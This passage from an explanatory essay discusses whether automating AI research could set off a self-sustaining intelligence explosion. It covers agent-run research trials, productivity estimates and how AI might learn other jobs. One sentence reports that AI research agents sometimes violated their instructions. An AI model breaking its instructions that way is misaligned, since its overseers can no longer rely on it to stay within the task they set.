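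Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering for two projects, but the reviewers rejected both resulting papers. Another attempt at one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result. Kirgis and colleagues read the full records of the agents' work and found that the agents sometimes violated instructions and tended to fail in the same ways.

Two projects are far too few to estimate how often such agents would succeed. The reviewers knew the subject extremely well, but they had already answered the questions themselves, which may have made them harder to convince. Still, the study suggests that engineering ability alone is not enough for good research. Copies of Claude did beat human researchers in Anthropic's experiment on weak-to-strong generalization, but in that experiment they had a score to raise.

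Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether the feedback loop is strong enough for progress to speed up by itself. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI systems. In their model, progress speeds up by itself only if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much AI tools help engineers imply a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, research would become 2.4 times as productive at 9% per point, compared with four times at 15%.

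The estimate depends on reported gains in engineers' productivity, which people can judge poorly. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. Today's tools are much better, but people's impressions of their effect can still be unreliable. Writing code faster is also different from discovering better training methods. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, warn that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise.

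If the estimate is roughly right, AI progress would currently slow down if companies stopped adding people and computers. In the table's terms, each step would take longer than the last even without a handicap from data. Progress has remained fast partly because companies have kept adding both people and computers. But Cunningham and colleagues report that the 9% figure has been rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Such an acceleration might not last, because the loop could run into a new shortage.

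### From AI research to everything else

An AI system that became superhuman at AI research wouldn't necessarily be a superintelligence. Chalmers pointed out that programming ability might grow explosively without producing the ability to solve social problems or make peace. Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish between the narrow abilities that improve AI training and the broader ones that matter to the economy.

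Forethought expects the broader abilities to follow fairly quickly. It argues that methods of learning transfer to unfamiliar tasks much better than trained networks, which often do badly at them. For example, AlphaZero's training method works for both chess and Go, even though a network that has learned chess can't play Go. Similarly, some people have learned string theory, though human brains didn't evolve for it. If AI systems discovered a much better way to learn, they could probably use it to learn medicine or law as well.

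Machines would still need something to learn from. Forethought suggests that 1,000 people in each job could record their screens and wear cameras on their heads, which would produce more than 300 years of experience per job in four months. Companies might refuse to share what makes them successful, but Forethought thinks they could agree to let an AI system learn from their records if it worked only for them. It guesses that in competitive industries, AI would learn to automate most work within a year of the explosion.

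Sceptics answer that getting good at most things takes practice, and that for many tasks the necessary data don't exist. A better learning method can't extract lessons from unrecorded events, and an AI system can't build a realistic simulation of something it doesn't understand. If its designers, human or machine, also can't tell whether it has succeeded, they can't correct it.

The recordings might be enough to teach a machine to prepare a tax return or write a contract, because people usually find out fairly soon whether they have done these things properly. But 1,000 people collect those 300 years of experience in only four months, so none of the recordings would show what happened five years after a surgeon chose one operation over another, or whether a new way of teaching children to read still helped them as adults.
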